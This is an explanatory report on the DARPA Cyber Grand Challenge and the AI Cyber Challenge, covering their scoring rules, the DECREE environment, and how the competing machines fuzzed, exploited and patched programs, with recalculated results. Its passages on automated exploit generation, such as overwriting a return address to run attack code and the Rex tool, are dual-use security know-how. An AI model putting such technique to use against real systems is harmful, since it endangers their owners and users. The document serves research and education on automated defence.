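# The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge: What Automated Contests Show About Attacking and Patching Software

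## The two contests and the question they bear on

The Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge were prize contests for programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, ran both. The first ended in August 2016 and the second in August 2025. The organisers called these programs cyber reasoning systems. Both contests left detailed records of what the systems did under known conditions. These records bear on the open question of whether, as machines take over this work, the people who break into software gain more than the people who repair it.

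When DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013, it assumed that attackers already had the advantage. It attributed this to the long delay between the first report of a flaw and the widespread installation of a fix, and to experts writing every fix by hand, which could take months. The agency wanted machines that could reason about flaws, write fixes and deploy them "on a network in real time". It predicted that the first generation would not compete with expert analysts or protect networks in everyday use, and compared these machines to the driverless vehicles in its 2004 Grand Challenge, which were not ready for highways.

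More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, which had prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, according to DARPA's programme page, *CGC*. The final was a capture-the-flag contest, in which each player defends its own copy of some software while breaking into the other players' copies to collect hidden pieces of data, the "flags". People had played such contests for years, but DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) barred all human help with analysing programs or writing patches. The agency enforced the ban physically on the day. Its *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) required staff to clear wireless devices from the area around the machines and disconnect every cable that led out of it.

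DARPA (2023) announced the AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, on 9 August 2023. This time the target was open-source software, which anyone may read, reuse and change, and much of which is maintained by volunteers. The Linux Foundation, an open-source industry body, says such code is in roughly 80% of modern software stacks, including those of power grids and factories. The health research agency ARPA-H joined as a partner because hospitals depend on the same code, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied technical support and credits for their services. *SoK* (2026), a study by Zhang, Park and colleagues that draws on the contest's full database, reports that 42 teams entered and that a semifinal in August 2024 at DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas, cut them to seven. Defense One reported in *Can AI spot vulnerabilities in infrastructure software?* (2024) that each finalist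 received $2 million to keep working.

The scored final round ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on calls to language models. DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025 and awarded the top three teams $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Prizes across all stages totalled $29.5 million, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* programme page. DARPA (2024) announced after the semifinal that finalists would have to agree to publish their systems as open-source software to receive prize money, a condition that the 2016 contest had lacked.

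### The life of a vulnerability

An invented example shows what these systems have to do. A clinic runs a server program that receives X-ray images over a network. Each image file starts with a fixed four-byte marker, then the length of the patient's name, then the name itself. The programmer set aside 64 bytes of memory for the name and wrote a loop that copies as many bytes as the length field states, without checking that they fit. A 200-byte name therefore overruns its space and overwrites the memory next to it. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. It is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner does not want.

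A flaw is a zero-day as long as the program's maintainers (the people responsible for its code) do not know of it. For example, Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected a large part of the web's traffic, existed for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it and circulated a fix in 2014 (DARPA, 2016). Contest organisers usually plant the flaws themselves, and these are called synthetic vulnerabilities.

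*Discovery.* The oldest automatic method is fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. Feeding inputs through a whole server is slow, so testers write a harness, a small program that passes each input directly to the part under test, here the image reader. They often also build the software with a sanitizer, extra code that halts it at the first illegal memory access, because a small overflow may otherwise go unnoticed. The four-byte marker is an obstacle because the program immediately rejects any file without it, and a fuzzer guessing blindly would produce it about once in 4.3 billion tries.

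Symbolic execution gets past this sort of barrier by calculating a suitable input. It treats the input bytes as unknowns, follows the program's branches and collects the conditions they impose, for example, that the first four bytes must equal the marker and the length must exceed 64. A solver then computes a file that satisfies them all. The number of possible paths multiplies with every branch, so the method becomes very slow on large programs. Good systems combine it with fuzzing and use it only where the fuzzer is stuck.

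The 2016 teams had nothing like language-model agents. Such an agent is a large language model, a program trained on text and code to generate more of both, connected to tools in a loop. The model takes in the source code of the image reader, identifies the unchecked length and writes a test. Ordinary software runs the test and returns the result so the model can try again. Zhang and colleagues found that all the AIxCC teams that used models to create fuzzing inputs had them write short Python scripts to produce the inputs, rather than write the inputs directly.

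A claim that the image reader has a flaw is worth little without a proof of vulnerability, which demonstrates the flaw. The two contests differed in how much proof they required. For AIxCC, DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defined a vulnerability by a crash that an input can cause through a harness. A single file with a 200-byte name would be enough if it crashed the image reader every time.

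An *exploit* is an input or program that takes over the target program or extracts data from it. Near the 64 bytes, the computer may store the address of the instruction it will run after the name-reading routine ends. An attacker who picks the right bytes for the overlong name can replace that address with one of their own and take over the program. The 2016 final required an exploit. According to LegitBS's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE*, a machine could prove control by making the target crash at an address the referee had just chosen, with a second chosen value in one of the processor's registers. Alternatively, it could read out bytes from a secret region of memory. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by the people who designed the scoring, describes these proofs as stand-ins for remote takeover and theft of secrets. AIxCC has no data on the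 step from crash to break-in, which is the step attackers care about most.

A patch is a change to a program meant to remove a vulnerability and keep the program working. In 2016 the machines received only compiled programs, the instructions that a processor runs, and submitted whole replacement programs. The AIxCC systems had the source code and submitted edits to it. For the clinic's server, one added line that rejects any name longer than 64 bytes may be enough.

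Even this line can be wrong in many ways. The same careless copy may occur in a second routine that the patch misses. The new check may reject every name over 20 bytes, which stops the crash but also turns away many real patients. Or the rejection may skip a clean-up step, so that the server slowly runs out of memory. A patch that passes the automatic tests but leaves the flaw, breaks a function or adds a new fault is called semantically incorrect. Such patches are hard to count because they have already passed the tests that should expose them.

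*Release and installation.* The maintainers review the patch, merge it into their code and publish a new version. The clinic's server stays open to attack until someone there installs the update, which can take a long time. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find where the flaw was.

### What one would have to measure

Whether automation favours attackers or patchers is too broad a question for contest logs to answer, but each contest recorded some of the measurable quantities it depends on. An attacker needs one usable flaw and one machine without the fix, while a defender needs every step from discovery to installation to go right. A system that speeds up only some of those steps may therefore leave machines as exposed as before.

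| Quantity | Cyber Grand Challenge (2016 final) | AI Cyber Challenge (2025 final) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found against flaws fixed | Exploits that worked on rivals' services, and services that no rival broke | Planted flaws proved, and planted flaws patched |
| Time | Rounds of about four and a half minutes | Time from receipt of a task to each submission |
| Cost | No part of the score | Spending on cloud computing and language models |
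| Correctness of the fix | Resistance to rivals' exploits | Resistance to crash inputs from all teams and the organisers, plus later review |
| Harm done by the fix | Lost functions, lost speed, extra memory, larger files | Lost functions |
| Installation | Automatic, on a fixed schedule | None |

Calculating a share of flaws requires knowing the total number. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, and Price and colleagues remark that if a technique for listing them all existed, there would have been no need for a Cyber Grand Challenge. Contests have an advantage here because organisers know how many flaws they planted. However, planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. AIxCC reduced this problem somewhat by also giving credit for any real zero-day that a system found in the code.

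The 2016 contest counted a service as secure in a round if no rival's exploit succeeded against it. This was an imperfect measure of fixing, because a service could pass with a flaw that no attacker had found. AIxCC came closer to counting repairs, since the organisers ran every patch against known crash inputs, but a patch that passes those tests may still fail on a new input.

The 2016 designers worried that a team could achieve perfect security with a program that does nothing. They therefore accounted for the harm a patch does by measuring availability, which is how well a patched service keeps its functions and speed, and multiplying the rest of the score by it. For AIxCC, DARPA required that a patch apply cleanly and that the patched software still build and pass the functional tests. None of these checks would catch a patch that made the clinic's server run at half speed.

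### Live combat and a repair bench

The contests differed most in what happened to an exploit or patch after a machine produced it. In 2016, all seven machines received the same challenge sets, each a networked service made of one or more programs. Every machine had to keep its own copies running while the others attacked them. LegitBS (2016) explained that the machines uploaded their exploits and replacement programs to the scoring system and had no direct access to the servers, unlike human players in most contests of this type.

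Patches then went live without human approval, on a timetable that favoured the attacker. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), an exploit submitted in one round ran in the next. A patch submitted in that same round took the service offline for the next round, at a score of zero, and took effect only in the round after that. During the downtime, rivals could download the patch and search it for remaining flaws. Price and colleagues wanted to imitate the real world, where downtime is expensive. This was a reasonable choice, but it means that the organisers' rules set part of the balance between attack and repair, because a machine that found an exploit and a patch at the same time could use the exploit one round earlier.

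AIxCC had no live services, and the teams did not attack each other. Each system worked on its own copy of the code and sent its proofs and patches to the organisers' server. Teams could still lower each other's accuracy, because the organisers tested each patch against crash inputs from every team and a rival's input could defeat it, as Trail of Bits, one of the finalists, pointed out in *AIxCC finals* (2025). This is a useful test of a patch, but it involves no break-in and no defender who has to respond while under attack.

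No AIxCC patch protected a running system during the contest either. DARPA (2025) promised that the planted flaws would never enter the public versions of the software, so no user was exposed to them or had to install a fix. For real flaws, the plan was to notify the maintainers, who would then have to review and publish a fix. In 2016 a rule set the delay for installing a patch at one round of downtime, and in 2025 there was nothing to install. Neither contest therefore measured the last step in the clinic's story, in which somebody installs the update.

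## How the 2016 contest was played and how its machines worked

DARPA chose the seven finalists in a 24-hour qualifying event that began on 3 June 2015. Of the 104 teams that had signed up, 28 took part, according to *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a slide talk by Davidson, a leader of the team that later came second. Each system received 131 compiled programs with planted flaws. For every program it could return a patched replacement and an input that crashed the original. People could restart a system that had stalled, but they could not use anything they learned from the programs.

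The organisers tested each replacement with crash inputs from the programs' authors and from the other teams. A replacement that blocked none of the authors' inputs scored zero, even if the team had found a way to crash the original. The authors' inputs counted for more because the event was open to anyone online. Price and colleagues worried that a team might register sham competitors, have them submit attacks it already knew how to block, and collect points for blocking them.

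Qualifying depended on how well a system's patches performed as well as how many flaws it found. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the company's system found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94, but finished ninth and did not qualify. The system from Shellphish, a hacking team based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, qualified after crashing 42 programs and protecting 49. The team's own account, *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), attributes this partly to the speed of Shellphish's patches. It adds that one of the teams with the most crashes failed to qualify because its patches performed badly.

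### One service over four rounds

The final took place on a live network, where timing mattered. Suppose all seven machines receive the clinic's image server in round 20. Machine A finds the overflow within minutes and submits an exploit. In round 21 the referee runs it against the six other copies, none of which can be patched yet. Machine B submits a replacement program during the same round. In round 22 B's service is down, and every rival can download the replacement. The patched copy goes live in round 23.

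This timetable also let A study B's patched copy during round 22 and submit a new exploit before the round ended. The exploit would run in round 23, the patched copy's first round of service. The same delays applied to network filters, rules that block or alter suspicious traffic before it reaches a service.

Each round lasted at least 240 seconds and was followed by an unscored break of at least 30 seconds, according to DARPA's published answers to the teams. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in about nine hours and thirteen minutes, an average of one every five and three-quarter minutes. Up to 30 services ran at once, each for at least ten rounds, and 82 ran over the day.

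In every round the referee also sent thousands of ordinary requests, called polls, to check that the services still worked. According to DARPA's programme for the audience, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, the referee mixed the exploits in with the polls. A defending machine could see most of its traffic but had to work out which requests were attacks. An attacker could try up to ten times per round against each rival's copy of a service, with a different exploit for each rival. Failed attempts carried no penalty, so one team's machine sometimes guessed at the secret data. Price and colleagues found that one of these guesses was right.

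### The score for one service

Each machine received a score for every service in every round, and the sum of these was its final result:

Score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1. Security was 2 if no rival's exploit succeeded against the service that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n was the number of the six rivals whose copies of the same service the machine broke into. The live broadcast showed two contradictory versions of the scoring formula. The blogger fuzyll, who wrote about the contest in *The Only Winning Move*, later found the formula in a small graphic in the event brochure.

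| Case | Availability | Security | Rivals hit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect round | 1 | 2 | 6 | 400 |
| Untouched service that nobody breaks | 1 | 2 | 0 | 200 |
| Slow patch that nobody breaks | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 160 |
| Exploited service whose owner hits two rivals | 1 | 1 | 2 | 133 |
| Service down while a patch goes in | 0 | – | – | 0 |

In the 133-point case, the machine's two successful attacks raise its evaluation score to 1 + 2/6, or about 1.33, but the break-in halves its security score. It ends up with fewer points than a machine that did nothing and escaped attack.

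The terms multiply, so even a machine that exploited all six rivals earned nothing from a service it had broken itself. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) points out that during the downtime for a patch, the referee also suspended the machine's own exploits for that service. A machine earning 400 points per round gave up all 400 to install a patch.

A machine lost 200 points for patching a service that nobody was attacking. The patch earned back 100 points for each later round in which it stopped an exploit that would otherwise have worked. This scoring differed greatly from that of the qualifying event, where an unpatched program always scored zero. In the final, a machine had to estimate whether its rivals would break a service to judge whether a patch was worthwhile.

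### Why slow patches lost points and rivals saw every patch

Price and colleagues wanted the score to reproduce the pressures on real security products, many of which were never widely used because they slowed down the software they protected. Availability was the lower of two figures, one based on the share of polls that the service answered correctly and the other on the largest of its extra memory, processor time, elapsed time and a quarter of its growth in file size. The first 5% of overhead carried no penalty, in line with existing industry requirements, and beyond that the score fell steeply. The round of downtime discouraged teams from replacing a service repeatedly as a defence.

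The designers also hoped that penalising memory and processor use would push teams to correct individual flaws instead of wrapping whole programs in protective code. This did not work well. The programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could ruin a score, so the organisers had padded each one with a useless PDF file and code that computed a checksum over it. Teams discovered the padding, removed it and used the freed resources to add protective code.

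Publishing the patches let rivals search them for flaws and discouraged patches that worked only until someone looked at them. In practice, little inspection took place. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any machine exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. Team Shellphish did not dare to run their heavier analysis on rivals' patched programs, and knew of no team that did.

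They had good reason to be careful, because some teams booby-trapped their patches. Shellphish's replacements contained an instruction that froze QEMU, an emulator that many analysis tools rely on, and that also broke parts of the organisers' live display. Another team's replacements included a decoy overflow that looked easy to exploit but that the program could never reach on the contest hardware. It fooled several rivals into launching useless exploits. The rules also let teams copy a rival's patch and run it as their own, so multiple teams planted back doors in their patches, but nobody copied one. Because the patches received so little real inspection, the contest is weak evidence that they were sound.

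Teams also made little use of network filters. They could not measure beforehand how much a filter would slow down a service, and Team Shellphish counted only two teams that used them. One team used the speed measurement against its opponents. Once its exploit had scored, it put the victim's program into an endless loop that took processor time from the victim's other services. The organisers did not analyse whether this changed any scores.

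### DECREE, an operating system with seven calls

The machines could work without human help partly because DARPA had simplified the environment the programs ran in. DARPA created an operating system for the contest called DECREE (DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment). LegitBS's *What is DECREE?* (2016) describes it as a modified 32-bit Linux with its own format for programs.

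A program that needs something from outside its own memory has to ask the operating system for it by making a system call. Linux has more than 300 system calls. DECREE had seven, which let a program send data, receive data, wait until a connection was ready, claim memory, release memory, get random numbers and stop.

A symbolic executor works with unknown values, so it cannot simply pass a system call to the real operating system. Its builders have to write a model of what each call does. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues regard this as one of the biggest engineering burdens in building a cyber reasoning system, and DECREE removed most of it.

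DECREE also had no stored files and no threads (parts of a program that run at the same time). *cb multios*, a later conversion of the contest programs to ordinary operating systems, lists signals and shared memory among the other missing features. Without these sources of variation, a team that fixed the random numbers could repeat a run exactly. A fuzzer could therefore detect whether a change in the program's behaviour came from a change in the input.

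The small set of system calls also provided isolation. *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, an account by GrammaTech, one of the companies behind Xandra, says this limit would have made the machines useless if they had escaped onto the internet.

The programs were easier for the machines to handle than most real software. They needed no outside libraries, most were fairly small, and they had usually been compiled without optimisation, which makes machine code easier to analyse and leaves room to speed it up. DECREE also let programs run data on the stack, a working area of memory, as code. Modern systems normally forbid this because attackers exploit it. Many members of Shellphish thought DECREE was the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time. The machines' success rates in 2016 are therefore a poor guide to how they would have done on ordinary server software.

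### From a crash to an exploit

DARPA gave each finalist 64 servers with a combined 1,280 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory. According to Team Shellphish, all seven teams used a free fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL. It records which jumps between blocks of code each input causes, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and changes those further. The machines differed more in what they added to AFL.

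Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, used a tool called Driller, which combined AFL with a symbolic executor. To keep the number of paths manageable, the symbolic executor retraced only the inputs that AFL had kept. At each branch, it checked whether the other direction led to code that no input had reached, and if so, it calculated an input that would go there. AFL then mutated the new input.

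Xandra, a machine by GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, used a similar combination, along with the referee's polls, which were examples of valid conversations with a service. Xandra could not simply replay many of them. For example, a service might begin by sending a random code that the user had to repeat, so the previous round's code would fail. Xandra looked for text that had appeared on both sides of the recorded conversation but was missing from the service's new reply. It then substituted pieces of the new reply until the conversation got further into the program.

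This searching used most of the machine's resources. Xandra devoted 80% of its resources to offence, 10% to defence and 10% to management, according to Davidson. GrammaTech put Xandra's fuzzing rate at 1.8 million runs per second. Because Xandra also used the crashes it found to make patches, these shares do not show that attack takes eight times the resources of defence.

Mayhem, the machine from the company ForAllSecure, grew out of a research system at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues describe how that system analysed compiled programs and produced a working exploit for every flaw it reported. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* reports that the team spent thousands of hours over two years extending Mayhem for the contest, with much of that effort spent on its symbolic executor.

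From that work, the team concluded that it had been a mistake to look for a single best method. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) reports that fuzzing uncovered 67% of the flaws Mayhem found and symbolic execution 33%. These percentages understate symbolic execution's contribution, because it often reached a promising part of the code first and passed it to the fuzzer, which then triggered the flaw.

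In the final, the machines had to build exploits, not just crash programs. Mechanical Phish first tried a quick method, changing the crashing input one byte at a time and observing which bytes ended up in the address of the next instruction and in another register. This failed if the program transformed the bytes in a complicated way, so the team had built a slower tool called Rex for those cases.

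Shoshitaishvili and colleagues illustrate Rex's method with a function that sets aside 20 bytes for a name. If the name is longer, its next four bytes overwrite the return address, which is the memory address where the program should continue when the function ends. Rex treats all 24 bytes as unknowns and requires the first 20 to equal a short piece of attack code and the last four to equal the address where that code begins. A solver then computes a name that satisfies both conditions. When the function ends, the processor jumps to the start of the name and runs the attack code.

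The referee chose the required values only when an exploit ran, so each of Mechanical Phish's exploits included a small solver to calculate the right bytes. The finished exploits ranged from 226 to 3,791 lines of code, according to Shellphish's (2016) DEF CON slides. A third tool, Colorguard, handled flaws that leak data without causing a crash. It tracked the secret bytes as the program ran and calculated whether anyone could recover four consecutive secret bytes from the output.

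Rex worked through a fixed list of techniques. It could not first use a program's other functions to arrange the program's memory helpfully, as human attackers often do. During the final, Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but generated exploits for only 15. Errors in its own software account for part of this difference, including a stray line of code that disabled one exploit builder for services made of several programs. Still, a count of crashes, which is all that AIxCC required, may considerably overstate how many break-ins a machine could achieve.

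### Hardening and targeted patches

The machines had two ways to protect a program. General hardening adds protective code throughout the program and does not require knowing of a flaw. A targeted patch changes the code around one flaw, so the machine has to find that flaw first.

Mechanical Phish hardened programs against overflows by adding code that scrambled each function's return address with a random number when the function started and unscrambled it when the function ended. An attacker who sent the clinic's server an overlong name could still overwrite the return address, but the server would then unscramble the attacker's address into a meaningless one. The server would most likely crash, and the attack code would not run. Mechanical Phish also added code that blocked programs from sending out any four consecutive bytes of the secret data.

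This kind of hardening leaves the original mistake in the program. The clinic's server would still crash on every overlong name, so anyone could shut it down by sending one. Under the rules of the final, though, the server would count as secure, because an uncontrolled crash was not a proof.

The qualifying event had counted any crash as a proof, so turning a takeover into a crash would not have helped there. For that event Shellphish built CGrex, a tool that found the instruction that crashed and inserted a check before it. The check made the program exit cleanly if the instruction was about to use memory it should not touch. At least one other team replaced crashing instructions with a command to exit. Both methods responded to a specific flaw, but neither corrected the underlying mistake, so the clinic's server would still have stopped working when it received a long name.

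Shellphish also planned targeted patches for the final, but it lacked the people to finish them and feared the downtime from repeated replacements, so its system, Mechanical Phish, relied on hardening alone. Xandra combined the two approaches. Its hardening placed a marker byte at every point where a function could properly return, and the program stopped if a function tried to return anywhere else. To save time, Xandra left out the check where it could prove that the return was safe. It then added targeted patches, which its team called point patches, where it had confirmed a crash. Mayhem likewise hardened a program first, then added safety checks around any flaws it found.

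Adding protective code was difficult because the machines had no source code. Inserting instructions into a compiled program shifts everything after them, so the addresses inside the program then point to the wrong places. Mechanical Phish usually converted the whole program back into assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions, and replaced the addresses with labels. It could then add the protective code and assemble a new program with correct addresses. It had to decide which numbers in the program were addresses and which were ordinary data, and a wrong guess could break the program. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubt that the method would work well on large, real-world software.

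A machine could thus earn a high security score in the final through hardening alone. Such a score does not show that the machine diagnosed a flaw or repaired it correctly.

### Choosing which version to run

Mechanical Phish produced up to three protected versions of each program. The most reliable one left the original code in place and inserted jumps to the new code, which made it slow. The second was reassembled, and the third was both reassembled and optimised. The optimisations often cancelled out all of the protection's overhead, but the third version was the most likely to malfunction. Mechanical Phish gave the optimised version priority and tested it only briefly, checking that it did not crash on a few fixed inputs. Because its own speed measurements had differed from DARPA's by about 10%, the team relied on the referee's feedback after a patch went live.

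Mayhem tested its patches more thoroughly before submitting them. It began generating test inputs as soon as a program arrived, then replayed them on each candidate patch to check whether the patch had broken a function or slowed the program. A decision step then compared the candidates with the original. Brumley explains that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, it could be better to keep the flawed original unless someone seemed to be attacking it. DARPA (2016) confirmed the day after the final that Mayhem had won.

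Every team had to program such choices without knowing exactly how DARPA would calculate the penalties. The agency kept the details secret to stop teams from tailoring their patches to the formula. It let them practise against a test system, but only in unannounced sessions of about 30 minutes, enough for five rounds. Price and colleagues later concluded that this had created too much ambiguity and led some teams to model the penalties incorrectly. Some machines in the final may therefore have left flawed programs unpatched, even with good patches ready, because their builders had misjudged the penalties for patching.

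## What the 2016 scores show about attacking and patching

Mayhem won the final with 270,042 points, and the last-place machine finished with 236,248. Team Shellphish later used the score data to count how often each machine broke into its rivals and how often rivals broke into it. In the table, a hit is one exploit working against one rival in one round, and a service-round is one service during one round.

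| Machine (team) | Final score | Hits on rivals | Services it exploited | Services where rivals exploited it | Service-rounds lost to exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 | 160 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 | 61 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 | 68 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 | 87 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 | 104 |
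| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 | 189 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 | 127 |

Skill at attack and defence explains little of this order. Mechanical Phish made the most successful attacks, on the most services, and rivals broke into fewer of its services than anyone else's, yet it came third. Davidson ranked the machines on each part of the score and placed Mayhem sixth in attack, sixth in defence and first in availability. Jima ranked last in attack and defence but third in availability. It finished ahead of Crspy, which ranked last in availability.

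The point values in the scoring formula account for much of this. At full availability, a hit on one rival added 17 points if any team had broken into the attacker's own copy that round and 33 if none had. Mechanical Phish's 402 hits were therefore worth between 6,700 and 13,400 points. Team Shellphish estimates that the machine lost about 17,000 points to downtime after its patches.

Mayhem won even though it broke down. Nighswander (2017), a member of the ForAllSecure team, says in the mailing-list post *CGC Wrapup Video* that the trouble started around round 30. The machine was taking too long to receive data, and it made its last successful attack in round 49. This mattered little to the result. DARPA's round-by-round scores show that Mayhem collected 125,028 points in the last 46 rounds, almost half the contest. Only Xandra did better, with 126,566, and the other five machines scored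 less than Mayhem even though they were still attacking and patching and it had more or less stopped working.

### A machine that did nothing

The blogger who had tracked down the scoring formula used DARPA's score files to estimate how a machine would have done if it had never patched or attacked anything. The main assumption was that if any machine's exploit worked against any rival's copy of a service in a given round, it would also have worked against the idle machine's copy. By this estimate, the idle machine would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000.

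Over the first 50 rounds, this imaginary machine would have earned 133,200 points, compared with Mayhem's 145,014. Over the last 46, when Mayhem was malfunctioning, the imaginary machine would have earned 125,300, or 272 more than Mayhem. Mayhem's whole advantage over doing nothing therefore came from the first 50 rounds.

Team Shellphish made the same calculation with a harsher assumption. Once an exploit had worked against anyone, they counted the idle machine's copy of the service as exploited in every later round, even if nobody was still attacking it. The idle machine would have scored 255,678 points, again placing third, but only 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish.

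Both results could be too high, because neither calculation counts exploits that never succeeded in the contest but would have worked against an unpatched machine. A machine that found an exploit after all its rivals had patched might never have launched it, or might have launched it without success. Team Shellphish doubt there were many such exploits, because Mayhem patched only ten programs, so its rivals almost always had an unpatched copy to attack.

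The calculations also err in the other direction, because they probably count some attacks that an idle machine would have escaped. Exploits were unreliable, and one that worked against one unpatched copy often failed against another. By the blogger's figures, the idle machine would have lost 259 service-rounds to exploits, while Jima, the machine with the worst defensive record, lost 189. The idle machine's exact place is uncertain, but it would clearly have finished among the real competitors, not far below the top.

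### What Mechanical Phish would have scored with other strategies

Mechanical Phish patched every service once, usually in the service's second round, but waited one more round if it had an exploit ready to launch. Its builders chose this rule because they expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, roughly the share that teams had crashed in the qualifying event. The actual figure was 20 out of 82, or 24%.

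The patches were also worse than the team had expected. In tests on the qualifying programs, fewer than 2% of the patches had broken a program or slowed it badly. In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it too slow. A timing error in its own software also made it submit different patches for the same service in successive rounds, and each submission caused more downtime.

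Team Shellphish calculated what its machine would have scored under other strategies. If the machine had attacked as it did but never patched, it would have come second with 267,065 points. It would have won with 271,506 if it had patched a service only after launching an exploit against it.

Attacking without patching scored about 11,400 points more than doing nothing, which scored 255,678. Patching after an attack added about another 4,400. Patching everything lowered the score by about 12,600 compared with not patching at all. The same patches therefore raised or lowered the score depending on where and when the machine installed them.

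Patching a service only after attacking it worked well for two reasons. A working exploit proved that the service could be broken, which was true of only a minority of services. Launching the exploit also put the attacker's own copy of the service in more danger, because victims could record the exploit from their network traffic and send it back.

The simulated first-place result is fragile because Team Shellphish did not adjust the other machines' scores. With fewer patches, Mechanical Phish would have been easier to attack, and its rivals would have earned more. Mayhem could have made up the 1,464-point margin with between 44 and 88 extra hits. The gap between patching everything and patching selectively is larger and more trustworthy.

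Davidson's slides give a similar breakdown for all seven machines, separating the points each lost by defending services that nobody exploited from the points it gained by defending services that somebody did.

| Machine | Services nobody exploited | Exploited services | Net effect of defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
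| Rubeus | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

Only Mayhem and Xandra gained more points from their defences than they lost. Xandra gained the most but lost nearly all of it on services that nobody broke into. Mayhem gained less but lost almost nothing, as one would expect since it patched only ten programs. Davidson's slides don't explain how these totals were calculated, but the figure for Mechanical Phish is close to the 12,613 points that Team Shellphish calculated it had lost by patching. Together, the seven machines lost about 114,000 points defending services that nobody broke into and gained about 49,000 on the others.

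### Errors in the measurements

Some of these losses may have come from how the organisers measured availability. All machines ran identical, unpatched programs in a service's first round, so their availability scores should have been the same, but Team Shellphish found that the averages ranged from 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish to 0.9985 for Jima. The team calculated that if the luckiest and unluckiest teams had swapped places, the gap between their scores would have changed by 3.2%. That is more than the gap between any two adjacent teams from second place to sixth, though Mayhem would still have won.

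An error of this size would also affect the idle machine's result. The blogger assumed the machine had perfect availability. With Mechanical Phish's average availability, it would have scored about 253,950 points instead of 258,500 and come fourth.

In round 39, Mechanical Phish patched one service, and the measured speed of all its other patched services dropped sharply. The machine treated this as evidence that those patches were bad and withdrew them all, which caused more downtime. Over rounds 40 to 42, it scored about 4,900 points less than an idle machine would have. Team Shellphish call this "cross-talk" between the measurements, and two other teams, Deep Red and CodeJitsu, told them about similar problems.

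The designers have a different explanation. Price and colleagues describe an unnamed machine that patched nearly everything and then withdrew good patches. They attribute this to one of the machine's own services, which used so much processor time that it slowed the others on the same server. If this was Mechanical Phish, the measurements were correct and a bad patch had in fact slowed the other services. A company that installed such a patch on a shared server would have the same problem.

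Nobody outside DARPA could easily settle such questions, because the agency's public data left out the code that calculated the scores and the operating-system kernel used in the final (Stortz, 2017, *DARPA CGC Recap*). All the recalculations therefore rely on the recorded scores and on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

### When a patch paid for itself

Simple arithmetic shows when a machine should have patched. Suppose a service has *n* rounds left and the machine has a perfect patch, one that stops every exploit and doesn't slow the service. Let *p* be the chance that some rival breaks into the unpatched service in any given round.

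An unpatched service earns 200 points in a round when nobody breaks in and 100 when somebody does, or 200 − 100*p* on average. Over *n* rounds that makes *n*(200 − 100*p*). A patched service earns nothing in the first round, when it is down, and 200 in each round after that, a total of 200(*n* − 1). Patching is better if

200(*n* − 1) > *n*(200 − 100*p*), which simplifies to *p* > 2/*n*.

A perfect patch raises a team's score if rivals would otherwise break into the service in more than two of the remaining rounds. If the patch reduces availability to *a*, the condition becomes *p* > 2(1 − *a*) + 2*a*/*n*. The table gives the chance of a break-in per round above which patching raises the score.

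| Rounds left | Free patch | Patch costing 5% of availability | Patch costing 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 48% | 72% |
| 10 | 20% | 29% | 56% |
| 17 | 12% | 21% | 49% |
| 30 | 7% | 16% | 45% |

A patch that halves availability can never pay, since even a service that rivals break into every round earns 100 points.

The real values follow from the blogger's totals. A machine with 400 points for every service in every round would have scored 568,800, so there were 1,422 service-rounds, or about 17 for each of the 82 services. The idle machine would have earned 284,400 points without attacks and 258,500 with them, a difference equal to 259 exploited service-rounds, or 18% of the total. That rate is between the two thresholds for 17 rounds, so patching everything would have gained points if the patches didn't reduce availability and lost points if they reduced it by 5%.

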